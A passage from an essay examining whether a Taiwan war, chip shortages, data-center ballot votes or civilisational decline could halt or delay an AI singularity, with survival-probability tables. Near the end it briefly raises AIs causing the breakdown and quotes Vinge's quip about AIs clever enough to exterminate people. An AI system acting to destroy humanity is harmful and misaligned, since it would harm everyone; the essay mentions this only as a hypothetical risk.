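5. TSMC packages the chip and its memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

According to an undated guide by MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and an ASML machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the whole contract chipmaking market, including older kinds of chip, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026).

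Memory is just as hard to replace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers have effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The memory makers also depend on ASML. SK Hynix alone plans to buy about $8 billion of ASML's machines by the end of 2027 (Garg, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, 2026).

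### A war over Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. Vision of Humanity, a website on the economics of peace, estimates that even a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion and reduce its output by 2.8 percent in the first year. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, the chief American representative in Taiwan, said a conflict could cost more than World War II.

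AI would probably suffer much more than the average industry, but it might not have to stop. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI. If a war destroyed all of TSMC's share and left the other 10 percent, that remainder would nearly cover what AI used, provided the makers of phones and computers gave up their share of it. However, engineers would have to redesign the chips for other factories, and somebody would have to replace TSMC's packaging. AI's demand for wafers is also growing.

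Rebuilding would be slow. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first factory there began mass production in early 2025, according to The Hilltop (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reported in 2026 that only one of six planned factories was operating. WaferTech, a factory TSMC started in the United States in the 1990s, took four years to start running normally, according to SemiAnalysis. An expert quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that one well-placed missile could stop the supply of new iPhones for three years.

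Three to five years therefore seems reasonable for a first replacement factory, but not for replacing Taiwan. Researchers at the Stimson Center think American factories are unlikely to replace Taiwan in the foreseeable future. The American factories also had help that might be missing after a war. For example, when WaferTech got into trouble, TSMC sent a senior executive from Taiwan to stabilize it.

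Existing chips would keep working in the meantime. If the world's AI computing power had been doubling every year and then stayed flat for five years, it would be at 1/32 of the level the old trend predicted, but no lower than when the war began. Researchers could still look for better software, so a war over Taiwan would do less to prevent an explosion driven by software than an explosion that depended on new chips. The war could also reduce the American lead, because American laboratories rely on TSMC more than Chinese ones do.

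The supply chain concentration that makes a war so damaging may also make it less likely. Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility in *The Chain of Peace* that dependence on ASML could deter a war over Taiwan more effectively than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. If so, export controls that push China to develop its own supply chain may gradually weaken that deterrent.

### Would society restrain AI by itself?

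The physicist Theodore Modis, who used Windows release dates to argue against a singularity, also claimed that societies restrain runaway trends, often without anyone planning it. His main example is US car accident deaths, which rose quickly until the mid-1920s, then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year until about 1980, although the number of cars kept growing. AIDS deaths leveled off in the 1990s close to the 2.3 percent of all deaths he had projected from data up to 1988. He thought nuclear power had grown abnormally fast in the 1970s, and that this speed, more than nuclear power itself, provoked the opposition that slowed it.

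Modis's forecast for AIDS was impressive, but his theory as a whole has serious problems. Annual car deaths in the United States fell well below 24 per 100,000 people after 1980. Modis attributed this to people flying instead of driving, but Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2019 as in 1980. Seat belts, safer cars and stricter drunk-driving laws, all adopted deliberately, explain the decline better. Modis also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent for about a decade, but it kept rising and had passed 60 percent by the early 2020s.

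The theory is also hard to refute. If a trend slows, Modis can say that society restrained it, and if it continues, he can say that it never became dangerous enough to provoke restraint.

The American votes on data centers in November 2026 provide a newer test. Voters sided with limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over pollution. Voters were reacting against rapid growth, much as Modis would expect.

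The votes restrict AI much less than the lopsided results suggest, though. A CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) describes all 41 measures as restrictions, but 13 of them would have favored data centers or expressed support for them, and voters rejected those. Of the 27 limits that passed, five were full bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month pauses. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding. Twenty-one were in Ohio, and a company that loses a site there can look for one in another state.

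Chip sales show no sign of restraint so far. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's revenue was on course to grow 44 percent in 2026. That forecast came before the November votes, so it can't show their effect, but voters had already favored limits in all six earlier local contests.

A refusal would be far more effective if it targeted chips instead of data centers. Thousands of towns could host a data center, but the Dutch government alone could stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines. Governments with this power also want AI for themselves, so they have used export controls to slow a rival rather than to stop the technology. To halt AI, they would have to agree that the shared danger outweighed their own advantage.

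### What people can rebuild

In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, Anders Sandberg observed that people have seldom lost a useful technology permanently. Some techniques disappeared, such as the Roman recipe for concrete, but Greek engineers could generally do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier, and more. Even forgotten knowledge may survive in ruins or translated manuscripts. Sandberg allowed that a global disaster could wipe out technologies that need a complex international economy, but he expected the loss to be temporary unless the disaster changed how human societies work.

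Advanced chips are the kind of technology he made this exception for. A trained AI model is easy to copy and store, but it is useless without a machine to run it, and instructions for making the machine may not be enough to build one. TSMC already knew how to make chips when it opened WaferTech, but it still needed four years to get the factory working properly.

Past recoveries give some reason for optimism. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most Japanese cities bombed in World War II, including Hiroshima, had regained their relative size within about 15 to 20 years. But these cities recovered while other countries could still sell them food, fuel and machinery.

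Plague, war and the loss of its richest provinces had nearly destroyed the Byzantine Empire by the early eighth century. Tainter credits its survival to deliberate simplification. The government cut soldiers' pay to a quarter of the earlier rate, gave them land to live on, and merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. After 840, the empire nearly doubled in size.

However, the recovery took about two centuries, and the empire achieved it by giving up much of its complexity. Few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and cities shrank to fortified hilltops. A modern society that saved itself this way probably couldn't make AI chips for a long time.

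### The race in numbers

Suppose the chance that a breakdown stops AI for good is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of reaching year n without one is then (1 − p)^n:

| Yearly chance of breakdown | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 8% |

Nobody knows the right value of p, but the table shows that the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI advances. At 2 percent a year, breakdown would probably come first if a singularity takes 50 years, but probably not if it takes ten. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher as early as 2027, while the declines that Tainter studied took decades or centuries. If AI progress stays anywhere near that fast, a sudden war or pandemic is a much greater obstacle than gradual decline.

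A temporary breakdown would delay a singularity rather than prevent it. Suppose a singularity needs n years of work, the risk of a breakdown in each of those years is p, and each breakdown halts work for D years but destroys no progress. The average wait is n + npD years. With ten years of work and a 2 percent yearly risk, five-year interruptions would add only one year on average. Interruptions of 200 years, about as long as the Byzantine recovery, would add 40 years on average, although in most cases there would be no interruption.

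The largest omission is AI's possible effect on the risk. AI could help people make biological weapons or attack power grids, and a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might strike first. If the yearly risk started at 2 percent and rose by one percentage point each year, the chance of getting through ten years would be 51 percent, compared with 82 percent if the risk stayed at 2 percent. AI could also lower the risk, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

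Speed has a similar drawback. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, finishing in five years instead of ten raises the chance of success from 82 to 90 percent. If hurrying doubles the yearly risk to 4 percent, the chance falls back to 82 percent.

AIs might cause the breakdown. After the 2007 talk, someone asked Vinge how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. He said, "About four hours." Such a disaster would not support the skeptics' view, because it would result from a singularity.

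The formula also treats the world as a single society. If two blocs each faced a separate 2 percent yearly risk, and either could reach a singularity alone, the chance that at least one survived 50 years would be about 60 percent, compared with 36 percent for a single society. The chance that exactly one survived would be 46 percent, and the chance that both did would be 13 percent. Breakdown could therefore help unify a singularity by removing one competitor. But the American and Chinese blocs don't face fully separate risks, because a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could stop both at once.
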